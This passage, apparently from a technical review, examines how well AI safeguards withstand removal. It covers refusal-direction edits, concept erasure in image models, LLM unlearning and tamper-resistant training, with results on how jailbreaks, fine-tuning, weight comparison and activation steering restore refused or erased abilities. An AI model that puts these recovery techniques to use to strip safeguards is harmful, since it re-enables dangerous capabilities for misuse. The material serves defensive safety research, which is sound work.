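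The researchers also tried ROSI on four models from the Dolphin series, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety rules. These models refuse too rarely for the averages to give a usable direction, so Abu Shairah and colleagues instructed them to reject harmful requests, measured the direction under that instruction, and then removed the instruction. Refusal rose from 50% to 86% in a model with three billion parameters and from 66% to 100% in one with eight billion, so fine-tuning the models to comply had left much of their ability to refuse intact. Although the larger model now refused every plain harmful request, 82% of one set of jailbreaks still worked on it, down from 90%.

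### Transferring refusal from a base model

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, restore refusals that a model loses in fine-tuning on harmless medical, legal or financial text. They measure the refusal direction in the original model and write it into the weights of the fine-tuned one. Their method, SPECTRA, uses this update:

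$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^\top \Pi W$$

The vector $r$ is the original model's refusal direction. $\Pi$ is a projection that keeps only the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful requests. If the matrix used to write $y$, it now writes

$$y' = y + \alpha\,(r^\top \Pi y)\, r$$

The further an output already points along the refusal direction, the further the edit pushes it. In the two-dimensional example, ignoring $\Pi$ and taking $\alpha = 0.5$ (much stronger than anything used in practice), the edit moves the average harmful request 3.1 further along the direction and the average harmless one only 0.6. The edit also changes far less of the model than ROSI does, because it modifies only one or two matrices in a single layer.

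Chhabra and colleagues tested five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The first results column shows how often the models complied with harmful requests when an attacker used the weights to compute a string of text that weakens refusal. The second shows how often they complied with plain harmful requests from the model's own field. The last two show the percentage-point increase in refusals of harmless requests after each edit.

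| | Computed attack text | Requests from its field | Extra false refusals, SPECTRA | Extra false refusals, ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | 0.2 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 0.1 | 9.5 |

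The gap in false refusals is expected from the two formulas, because only SPECTRA ties its push to signs of harm. SafeMERGE, which merges layers by direction, did worse than either, adding 15 points on average. Chhabra and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves and tuned their own method for each model, so the true gaps may be smaller. Most scores on general tests moved by two points or less in either direction. The largest drop, from 91% to 86% on yes-or-no questions, was in the finance version of Gemma 2, which also had the largest safety gain.

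They also looked into why the edit works, which few people do for a safety modification. In the medical version of Llama 2, the original model's direction protected much better than the fine-tuned model's. Without the projection, the edit cut the success rate of computed attack text from 31% to 4% using the original direction, but only to 25% using the fine-tuned one. The two directions differed at the last token before the answer, where the push along the original direction was much stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while the push along the fine-tuned one was only slightly stronger. Fine-tuning had weakened both directions by about the same amount, so that could not explain the gap in protection.

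The weakening came from earlier layers, which passed a fainter signal to the edited layer. The edited layer's own weights contributed almost none of it. The edit compensates for the fainter signal without repairing the earlier layers.

### Neither edit has faced removal

Neither paper reports testing whether someone could remove the edit. Abu Shairah and colleagues attacked their ROSI-edited models only through prompts. Chhabra and colleagues also used attacks that change how the model picks each word, and they computed new attack text against the edited models. This meant the attacker had the weights, but the attacker never altered them. Neither paper reports fine-tuning an edited model again, which is surprising because the research starts from the fact that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues knew about the threat of removal, since they had already published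 a separate defence against removing the refusal direction.

There is reason to expect these edits to be easy to find, because strengthening a direction should make it easier to measure, but nobody has tested this by experiment. A direction measured from a limited number of requests is always slightly off, because chance also shifts the averages sideways. The size of the tilt depends on how large that sideways error is relative to the gap between the averages. In the example, the gap is 5, so a sideways error of 0.5 tilts the measured direction by about six degrees. The exaggerated edit widens the gap to 7.5, which reduces the tilt from the same error to about four degrees.

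This holds only if the edit pushes harmful requests further than harmless ones. A uniform push would move both averages equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged. It could still be useful if it moved borderline harmful requests into refusal while harmless ones stayed well short of it, and ROSI may work partly in this way.

ROSI has a different weakness if a public twin exists. The edit adds a multiple of the same column vector, the refusal direction, to every matrix it changes, so subtracting the twin's weights would reveal that direction. SPECTRA's update also has the refusal direction as its column vector. Keeping the twin private might not hide much, because Chhabra and colleagues' results suggest a direction measured in the original model still works in its fine-tuned descendants.

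The edits make the refusal direction easier to measure, but this probably matters little in practice, because the direction was already easy to measure in 13 ordinary chat models. A bigger problem is that the edits rely on the same direction as the refusals they reinforce, so someone who removes the direction entirely also removes the reinforcement. A strengthened model might come to refuse through other mechanisms as well, but only a test could show whether it does.

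### More than one direction

Later research has found that refusal involves more than a single direction. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety training shifts the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal, and several smaller ones that strengthen or weaken it and correspond to features of the request, such as role-play or a hypothetical story.

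Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, depart further from the original account. Instead of averaging activations, they used an optimisation method to search for directions that control refusal, and found whole regions of them. Each region is a cone built from vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\}, \text{ leaving out the zero vector}$$

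Mixtures of these vectors also control refusal, as long as none of the coefficients $\lambda_i$ is negative. Together, these mixtures form a cone. Every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had such cones with up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone controlled refusal less well as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

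Two refusal directions at right angles can still belong to one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one also weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, and each affected refusal far more than a random direction did, although each new one had a smaller effect. The researchers used the same target answers in every search, which they list as a limitation because it may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

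The refusal direction also depends on why the model is refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

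Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the model refused almost everything. The wording of the refusals differed, however. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features. They found a core set of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal and many others specific to one or a few. When they suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they had declined for other reasons, so the safety direction doesn't account for all refusals.

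A protective edit that adds a refusal direction also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, unless something else in the edit distinguishes them from harmful ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that such steering is unsuitable as a principled safety mechanism. However, they steered their models much harder than a protective edit would, and SPECTRA's low rate of false refusals suggests that a selective edit can avoid most of this problem.

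### Harm and refusal as separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, shows that the ambiguity in the original measurement matters. The paper compares a model's activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that follows the request. It includes cases where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of the model's response, while those at the end of the full prompt grouped by whether the model refused.

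To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were separate causes, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for a harmful request and "No" for a harmless one, which reverses the usual link between harm and a negative reply. Moving the model's representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Moving it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same change makes a model refuse when it is given the request alone. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This fits the clustering of safety refusals in Joad and colleagues' results.

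Two later papers support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found it in a model trained to reason step by step. Reducing perceived harm led the model to label a request safe, while reducing compliance led it to say it could not assist. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the separation in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in the late ones. The harmfulness signal can also appear while a model is writing a harmful answer, even if the prompt never triggered it, but by then the refusal signal comes too late to change the answer's course.

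These findings narrow what Arditi and colleagues' result means without overturning it. A single direction accurately describes where someone can control refusal from outside, but it is a poor account of how the model comes to refuse, because several directions can do the same job, some parts of the process are specific to one kind of refusal, and the signal for harm is separate. Arditi and colleagues had found something close to the output end of that process.

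To defend against jailbreaks, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together, both while reading the request and while writing the answer. This cut the average jailbreak success rate by a factor of more than four on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They considered only attackers who use prompts and explicitly excluded those who edit or fine-tune the weights. Linking the two signals might make them harder to suppress, or it might give someone tampering with the weights one target instead of two.

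### Partly understood and still fragile

Arditi and colleagues found that identifying the direction refusal runs through made it easy to remove. If safeguards were fragile only because their mechanisms were unexplained, understanding this one should not have made it easier to attack. Opacity therefore cannot be the whole explanation for fragile safeguards.

The original worry may still apply to the refusals that Arditi and colleagues removed. Those refusals came from ordinary safety training, and researchers worked out the mechanism only afterwards, so the developers' ignorance may have been an indirect cause of the weakness. Trying to remove ROSI or SPECTRA edits would be a cleaner test, because their designers knew which direction they were strengthening, but nobody has tried it.

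Current understanding may also be too partial to help, and a complete account of how a model gets from a signal of harm to a refusal may lead to sturdier safeguards. In one encouraging result, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the refusals went away but the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged. They used the signal to build a detector, which caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in one model, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety filter. A company that hosts its own model could benefit from such a detector, but someone who downloads the model could switch it off like any other filter.

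Chhabra and colleagues applied both SafeMERGE, the less understood safeguard, and SPECTRA, the better understood one, to the same five fine-tuned models to count false refusals. Tampering with both sets of edited models in the same way would give a more direct comparison of which safeguard lasts longer. The result would need careful interpretation, because SafeMERGE blends whole layers while SPECTRA changes at most two matrices.

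## Does erasing a concept remove it or only hide it?

Edits to the refusal direction change whether a model answers but leave its knowledge in place. Concept erasure and unlearning are meant to remove the ability itself, so that someone who downloads the weights has nothing to restore. If they worked as intended, it would matter much less whether anyone could explain how. The evidence on concept erasure comes mostly from image generators, where researchers can see whether a concept has come back.

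### How erasure training works

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it gradually, often over 50 steps. At each step, a neural network takes the compressed noisy picture, the step number and an encoding of the prompt, and predicts which part of the picture is noise. The prompt influences this prediction through cross-attention layers, which connect parts of the picture to words in the prompt.

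The software normally makes the prediction twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference is what the prompt contributes, and the software exaggerates it so that the picture follows the text more closely:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z,t,\varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon(z,t,c) - \epsilon(z,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the noisy picture, $t$ is the step, $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $w$ sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt.

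A common kind of erasure training reverses the prompt's contribution. Slightly simplified, the loss that Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use in *Erased but Recoverable* is

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z,t,\varnothing) - \lambda\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z,t,\varnothing)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z,t,c) - \epsilon^* \right\rVert^2$$

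The original model, with weights $\theta_0$, stays fixed and supplies the target $\epsilon^*$. The model being trained has weights $\theta$, and $c$ is now a prompt that names the unwanted concept. The term in square brackets is what that prompt contributed to the original model's prediction. The minus sign moves the target in the opposite direction, and $\lambda$ sets how far. Training reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the squared distance between the new model's prediction and the target.

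Suppose a prediction has only two numbers, and the original model predicts (2, 1) for an empty prompt and (3, 3) for "church". The word contributes the difference, (1, 2). With $\lambda = 1$, the target is (1, −1), so after training the word contributes (−1, −2), which steers the picture away from churches as strongly as the word used to steer it towards them.

The loss depends only on the prediction for prompts that name the concept, so it doesn't measure whether the model could still draw a church from some other input. Other erasure methods skip training and calculate new cross-attention weights directly, but most of them still change how text affects the picture, according to *VisualErase* (2026).

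### Steering away or destroying

A model that draws something else when asked for a church may still be able to draw one. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model also produces a sensible picture when the prompt is a string of random letters. They distinguish two ways erasure might work. It might interfere with how prompts guide the picture, steering the model away from the concept but leaving the underlying knowledge intact. Or it might destroy the ability to produce the concept, so that the model is unlikely to produce it whatever guides the picture.

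To tell these apart, they applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, for ten objects and three artistic styles:

- Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula, and RECE repeats a similar calculation to block inputs that bring the concept back.
- Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses a loss like the one above. One version trains only the cross-attention layers, and the other trains the main network.
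- The task vector method trains a copy of the model to produce the concept more often, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely.
- STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains against them.

The table shows how often a separate image classifier recognised the erased concept, first with plain prompts and then under three probes. In the first probe, the researchers used the weights to search for an input that would bring the concept back. In the second, they added extra noise while the model was generating the image. In the third, the unedited model ran the first fifth of the steps and the edited model ran the rest. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

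| | Plain prompt | Searched-for input | Extra noise | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD, main network | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
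| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with plain prompts, but the probes reveal differences. The methods that best withstood the probes also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. UCE preserved unrelated concepts well and mostly steered the model away from the erased one. Gradient ascent came closest to destroying the erased concept, but the classifier then recognised only about half of the unrelated ones.

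Lu and colleagues also examined what the model generated in place of a concept as they strengthened the erasure. Under gradient ascent and the task vector method, it tended to settle on one closely related alternative, as if the prompt still guided the model but it could no longer produce the original picture. Under ESD, the replacements varied much more, which is consistent with the prompt no longer guiding the model.

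The division isn't clean, because some models resisted searched-for inputs but still produced the erased concept under other probes. The task vector model filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when the researchers masked part of the painting. Extra noise sometimes brought back an erased church in models that had also resisted those inputs, including ones erased by gradient ascent and STEREO. The third probe is weaker evidence than the others, because an unfinished picture from the original model already contains part of the concept.

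### Erased concepts that come back

None of those probes changed the erased model's weights, but anyone who downloads the model can change them. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, retrained models edited with ESD or UCE, either by reversing the erasure objective or by using a few pictures of the erased object. They then measured how often a classifier recognised ten erased objects.

| | Original model | After erasure | Reversed objective | Example pictures |
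|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In a timed test on one object, both kinds of retraining took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Results varied a lot between objects. French horns erased with ESD came back completely, but for tench (a kind of fish) erased with UCE, reversing the objective brought the score back to only 4.5%, compared with 68% in the original model.

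Retraining a model on an erased concept can teach it the concept again, so these results don't prove that the knowledge survived the erasure. In the tests on artistic styles, retraining on examples gave Caravaggio a similarity score of 0.97, compared with 0.23 in the original model, which suggests that the model learned something new from the examples. To tell recovered knowledge from new learning, researchers would need to give the same retraining to a model that had never seen the concept.

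Training an erased model on harmless pictures provides better evidence, because those pictures don't contain the erased concept and so can't reteach it. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained erased versions of Stable Diffusion on three sets of cartoon pictures that they had checked for nudity. Given suggestive and explicit prompts, the original model produced exposed body parts in 56.5% of pictures. ESD reduced this to 11.5%. Training on Pokémon pictures then raised it to 17.8%, on Naruto pictures to 24.3%, and on a third set, chosen to be close to the boundary of what is safe, to 40%. With a second erasure method, the rate rose from 4.3% to 37.8% after training on the third set. An erased Van Gogh style also partly returned.

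The unwanted pictures appeared early, before the models had picked up the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights first moved back towards their state before the erasure, then adapted to the new pictures. They saw something similar in FLUX.1, a stronger model whose developer has not explained how it made the model safe. After it was trained on Pokémon pictures without signatures, the share of its pictures with an artist's signature rose from 3% to 25%.

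Their remedy is to keep the erasure in a separate set of add-on weights, detach it while training on new pictures, and reattach it afterwards. With ESD, this kept exposed body parts to 6.1% on average across the three cartoon sets. It works for a company that controls the training or a user who wants to keep the safeguard, but anyone else can leave the add-on off.

In November 2026, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on newer erasure methods. They trained each erased model on a few pictures of a dog, then counted how often ordinary prompts brought back the erased concept.

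| | Nudity | Guns | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% → 50% | 2% → 24% | 2% → 8% |
| UCE | 28% → 54% | 8% → 10% | 2% → 2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% → 83% | 26% → 30% | 32% → 40% |
| SPM | 44% → 58% | 22% → 24% | 42% → 50% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% → 30% | 0% → 14% | 2% → 8% |
| ResAlign | 12% → 14% | 4% → 8% | 8% → 10% |
| SHACE | 2% → 6% | 0% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

The nudity figures are probably too high throughout because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies, but the increases are still informative. Co-Erasing had one of the two lowest nudity scores before the dog pictures and lost much of its effect afterwards. With prompts optimised to get around the erasure, its failures rose from 12% to 77%.

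SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, finds the attention heads that change least during ordinary fine-tuning and leaves them untouched during erasure, on the theory that later training would otherwise change them back and undo the edit. After training on the dog pictures, ordinary prompts for guns succeeded 6% of the time with this protection and 34% without it. But protecting 30 heads chosen at random, or the 30 least stable ones, did equally well on this measure, at 4%. Choosing the stable heads helped only against optimised prompts, so the theory explains at most part of the benefit. Li and colleagues also say that neither SHACE nor any other method of this kind can guarantee that a concept stays erased when someone deliberately trains the model on it.

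### Comparing the erased model with the original

The original version of Stable Diffusion is public, so anyone who wanted the concepts erased in these experiments could have used that version instead. The results matter most for a developer who publishes only the erased version of a model. When the original is also public, it helps outsiders study the erasure.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that comparing a model's weights before and after erasure is enough to work out what the developer erased. Their software works without generating pictures or being told the erasure method. It looks for the words whose internal encodings best account for the weight changes, and stops when the remaining words no longer stand out. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it named exactly the right set of objects in every test for ten of the twelve erasure methods. Its lowest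 score for any combination of image model and number of objects was 94%. Comparing pictures generated by the two models was much less reliable, finding only 16% of the erased objects when the developer had erased five with ESD.

The software relies on the erased concepts being in its vocabulary, and it doesn't restore them. But it worked about equally well whether the developer had calculated the edit with a formula or trained it in. This fits the expectation that, once a twin is public, how well the developer understands a change has little effect on whether outsiders can find it.

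Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used the original model to test whether a model with a concept erased could still respond to that concept. They measured how the original's internal activations differed between matching prompts, such as one with a cat and one with a dog. They then added part of that difference to the erased model's activations as it generated an image, without changing its weights or the prompt. In 40 of the 67 combinations of concept and erasure method they tested, the concept returned much more often than when they added a random direction instead. These included 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

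That count overstates the method's success, because it takes the better of two versions for each combination and reuses some of the test scenes. In a fresh test on cats, the concept returned in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for the random direction. The detector could also mistake cat fur for a cat.

This doesn't prove that the erased models kept hidden knowledge, because the added direction comes from the original model and carries information about the concept. It could even produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude only that the erased models still respond to such directions, and leave open how much the models had retained. Failures to recover a concept are just as hard to interpret. The main method rarely recovered Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, but a simpler direction brought back the brushwork of all three.

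### Unlearning in language models

Unlearning is the equivalent for language models. Developers train a finished model further on a forget set, which covers the subject it should lose, and a retain set of ordinary text, which is meant to protect everything else. Some methods make correct answers about the subject less likely. Others scramble or redirect the model's internal activations when the subject comes up.

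Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran one of the most thorough tests. They used eight methods to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology from Llama 3 8B, and saved each model at eight points during training. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that use only prompts and six that tamper with the model. The tampering attacks included changing internal activations, removing some weights, and fine-tuning on harmless or relevant text.

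They scored each method by how much knowledge it removed, minus the damage to general ability:

$$S = \frac{\left[K(M) - K(M')\right] - \left[U(M) - U(M')\right]}{K(M) - K(\text{random})}$$

$M$ is the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one. $K$ is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the dangerous subject, and $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. A perfect score of 1 means the model can only guess about the dangerous subject and has kept its general ability. For the best method, representation rerouting, $K$ fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ from about 0.65 to 0.64. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, so the score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

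The table shows accuracy on the dangerous questions before any attack and after the most successful attack of each kind.

| | Score | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PullBack and proJect | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
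| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation noising | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting almost reached the ideal score, but tampering then restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Within 16 steps, fine-tuning could largely undo every method that kept the model useful. In six of the eight cases, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The one method that withstood tampering was designed to do so, but it left the model hardly able to write fluently, and the model's conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

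Attacks that work in different ways also tended to succeed on the same models. Che and colleagues found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests many of the attacks exploit related weaknesses. All the models they tested were derived from Llama 3 8B, so other models may behave differently.

Some of the fine-tuning used relevant biology papers, so the model may have relearned the material, just as an image model may relearn an erased object when retrained on pictures of it. Here too, harmless training gives clearer evidence. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous ability of a model unlearned with RMU by training it on as few as ten unrelated examples, which could not have taught it biology. *KUDA* (2026) notes that storing the weights at lower numerical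 precision can also bring knowledge back, without any new text.

Training on part of the forgotten material can also restore the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger in which relearning recovered more than 88% of what the models had supposedly lost.

Newer methods have improved the ordinary scores, but it is less clear that they have solved this problem. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, against 0.83 for the next best, but it still did worse after the researchers trained the model on the forgotten material. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived than if it had returned after unrelated training, because the model was seeing the answers again. Still, the result shows that a high score before tampering is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. *PrivUn* (2026)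 criticises the standard unlearning benchmarks because they test only users who read a model's output, never those who alter the model.

### Is hiding an ability enough for a hosted model?

One could object that most people never have access to a model's weights. If a company hosts the model and users can only send it prompts, an ability that no prompt can trigger has no practical effect.

Che and colleagues' results partly support this. The best prompt attack raised accuracy by only two points for representation rerouting, and by one point each for PullBack & proJect and representation noising. A company that hosts its model can also filter requests and withdraw a faulty version. For such a company, an unlearning method that scores high and resists prompt attacks well may be a reasonable choice, even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

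But prompts alone can sometimes recover the knowledge. Erasure of language memory scored nearly as high, and the best prompt attack raised its accuracy from 24% to 38%. *REBEL* (2026) used an automated search that improves its prompts as it runs, and recovered knowledge that leading unlearning methods had supposedly removed. A company that has tested a fixed list of prompts therefore can't rule out a better one.

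Such a company could fine-tune its own model to get a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might extract. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models, and at least as well as private attacks developed by the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of 65. The estimate could still be too low, since *REBEL* reports that measures based on relearning can substantially underestimate what prompts recover.

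The objection fails if the weights leak, or if a company lets customers fine-tune the model on the company's machines. In the second case, filtering the fine-tuning data for harmful material won't necessarily help, because Kim and colleagues' cartoons would pass the filter.

When a model's weights are public, hiding an ability prevents accidental exposure and casual misuse among people who run the model unmodified. However, ordinary users often adapt open models to their own purposes, and they may bring back an erased concept without meaning to or noticing.

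### What attackers need to know

When an ability returns after unrelated training, it most likely survived the erasure. The person doing the training doesn't need to understand how the developer hid it. Someone who trains an image model on pictures of a dog doesn't even need to know that the model has been through erasure. Deliberate attackers need to know little more, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights automatically, whether or not they know what the safeguard changed.

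It is harder to judge from these results how much the developer's understanding matters, because nobody has a full explanation of any of the methods. UCE calculates a specific change to a known set of layers, while gradient ascent pushes the weights until the concept becomes unlikely and gives the developer no better idea of what has changed inside. Yet gradient ascent was much harder to get around in Lu and colleagues' tests, probably because it did more damage to the concept and to everything near it. This suggests that poor understanding is not the main source of weakness.

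They didn't retrain those models, though, and the language results are a reason for caution. Gradient difference, a related method, damaged Llama 3 so badly that its conversation score fell to 0.13, yet tampering still brought the dangerous knowledge back to 67%. Unlearning can therefore ruin much of a model's usefulness without removing the ability it targets.

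## Do safeguards built to resist tampering hold?

Tampering attack resistance (TAR), a method built for models with public weights, was the only unlearning method Che and colleagues tested that withstood tampering. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences, and the baseline for judging opaque modifications is how well these defences have held up. If determined attackers can undo every kind of safeguard, their ability to undo an opaque one is not a weakness specific to opaque safeguards.

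### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has the weights and enough computing power for hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but not a large fraction of the computing power used for the original training. Someone with that much could train their own model without safeguards.

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B so that hazardous text produced random-looking activations. They then trained it further to minimise

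$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\left(a(\theta); D_{\text{TR}}\right)\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights the developer will publish, and $a(\theta)$ is what they become after a simulated attack $a$ from a set $A$. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, calculated on hazardous text $D_{\text{TR}}$, is low if the attacked model is still safe. The second term protects general ability, using ordinary text $D_{\text{retain}}$:

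$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. The other part is the squared distance between the model's residual stream and the one it had at the start of this stage, when its weights were $\theta_0$. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between safety and ability.

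In each of 750 rounds, the training program fine-tunes copies of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ on the results. It then computes a change to the attacked weights that would lower this loss and applies it to the original weights. This shortcut ignores how changing the original weights would alter the course of the attack.

How long the model resisted an attack depended heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to push the attacker's own loss as high as possible, it resisted only the first few steps. They had more success with entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every next token the same probability. Training the model to stay that uncertain about hazardous text eventually blocked the simulated attacks for their full length.

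The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about three dangerous subjects, where guessing gives 25%. The last column is accuracy on unrelated subjects.

| | Undefended | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Best other method, average after attacks | Unrelated subjects, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
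| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods, but the model lost considerable general ability. The averages cover up to 26 attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. In biosecurity, six of the 26 attacks raised accuracy above 50%, and the most effective raised it to 68%, almost the undefended level. A version of TAR for refusals did less well. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

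### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, accepted that attackers would fine-tune the model and tried to make the result useless to them. Their method, SEAM, relies on gradients. A gradient has one number for every weight and points in the direction that increases a loss fastest, so training moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM's central term is their cosine similarity:

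$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert \, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

When an attacker takes a training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the loss on harmful answers, the loss on harmless ones changes by roughly $-\eta\,(g_a \cdot g_b)$, where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses. Suppose a model has two weights, $g_a$ is (3, 4), $g_b$ is (4, 3) and $\eta$ is 0.01. The dot product is 24, so the step also lowers the loss on harmless answers by about 0.24. If SEAM has reversed $g_b$ to (−4, −3), the same step raises that loss by about 0.24, and the model loses more of its general ability the further the attacker trains it.

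The full loss has two more terms:

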